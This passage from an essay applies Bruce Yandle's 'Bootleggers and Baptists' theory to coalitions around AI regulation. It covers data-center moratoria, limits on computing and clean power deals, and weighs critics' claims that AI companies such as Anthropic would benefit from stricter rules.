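The economist Bruce Yandle described another kind of alliance in 1983. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers could support them quietly without ever having to meet the Baptists.

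This differs from an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people hold different principles but openly defend the result. Yandle's bootleggers want private gain, and the public argument for the law doesn't mention them. They may also influence what the law says. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to low-sulfur western coal.

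Environmental critics and catastrophic-risk advocates are both Baptists in this story, since neither expects to make money from a limit on computing. A resident who wants lower electricity bills has a private interest, but states it openly. The ethics critics suspect that the bootleggers are AI companies. Schneier and Sanders argue that heavier regulation would suit Anthropic, which presents itself as the industry's careful, compliant supplier. That may be true, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, because a company can sincerely believe in a rule that benefits it.

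Companies that already own data centers also have a bootlegger's motive to support a construction moratorium, since they could profit from the scarcity it would create. So far they haven't supported one, and the Data Center Coalition publicly opposes the idea, presumably because its members expect to earn more by expanding than from scarcity.

Yandle's account fits the clean power deal much better. Companies rich enough to build their own wind and solar plants would gain an advantage over smaller rivals that can't, and environmental groups would give officials a respectable reason to approve the deal. Neither the companies nor the environmental groups would need help from people who fear a catastrophe.
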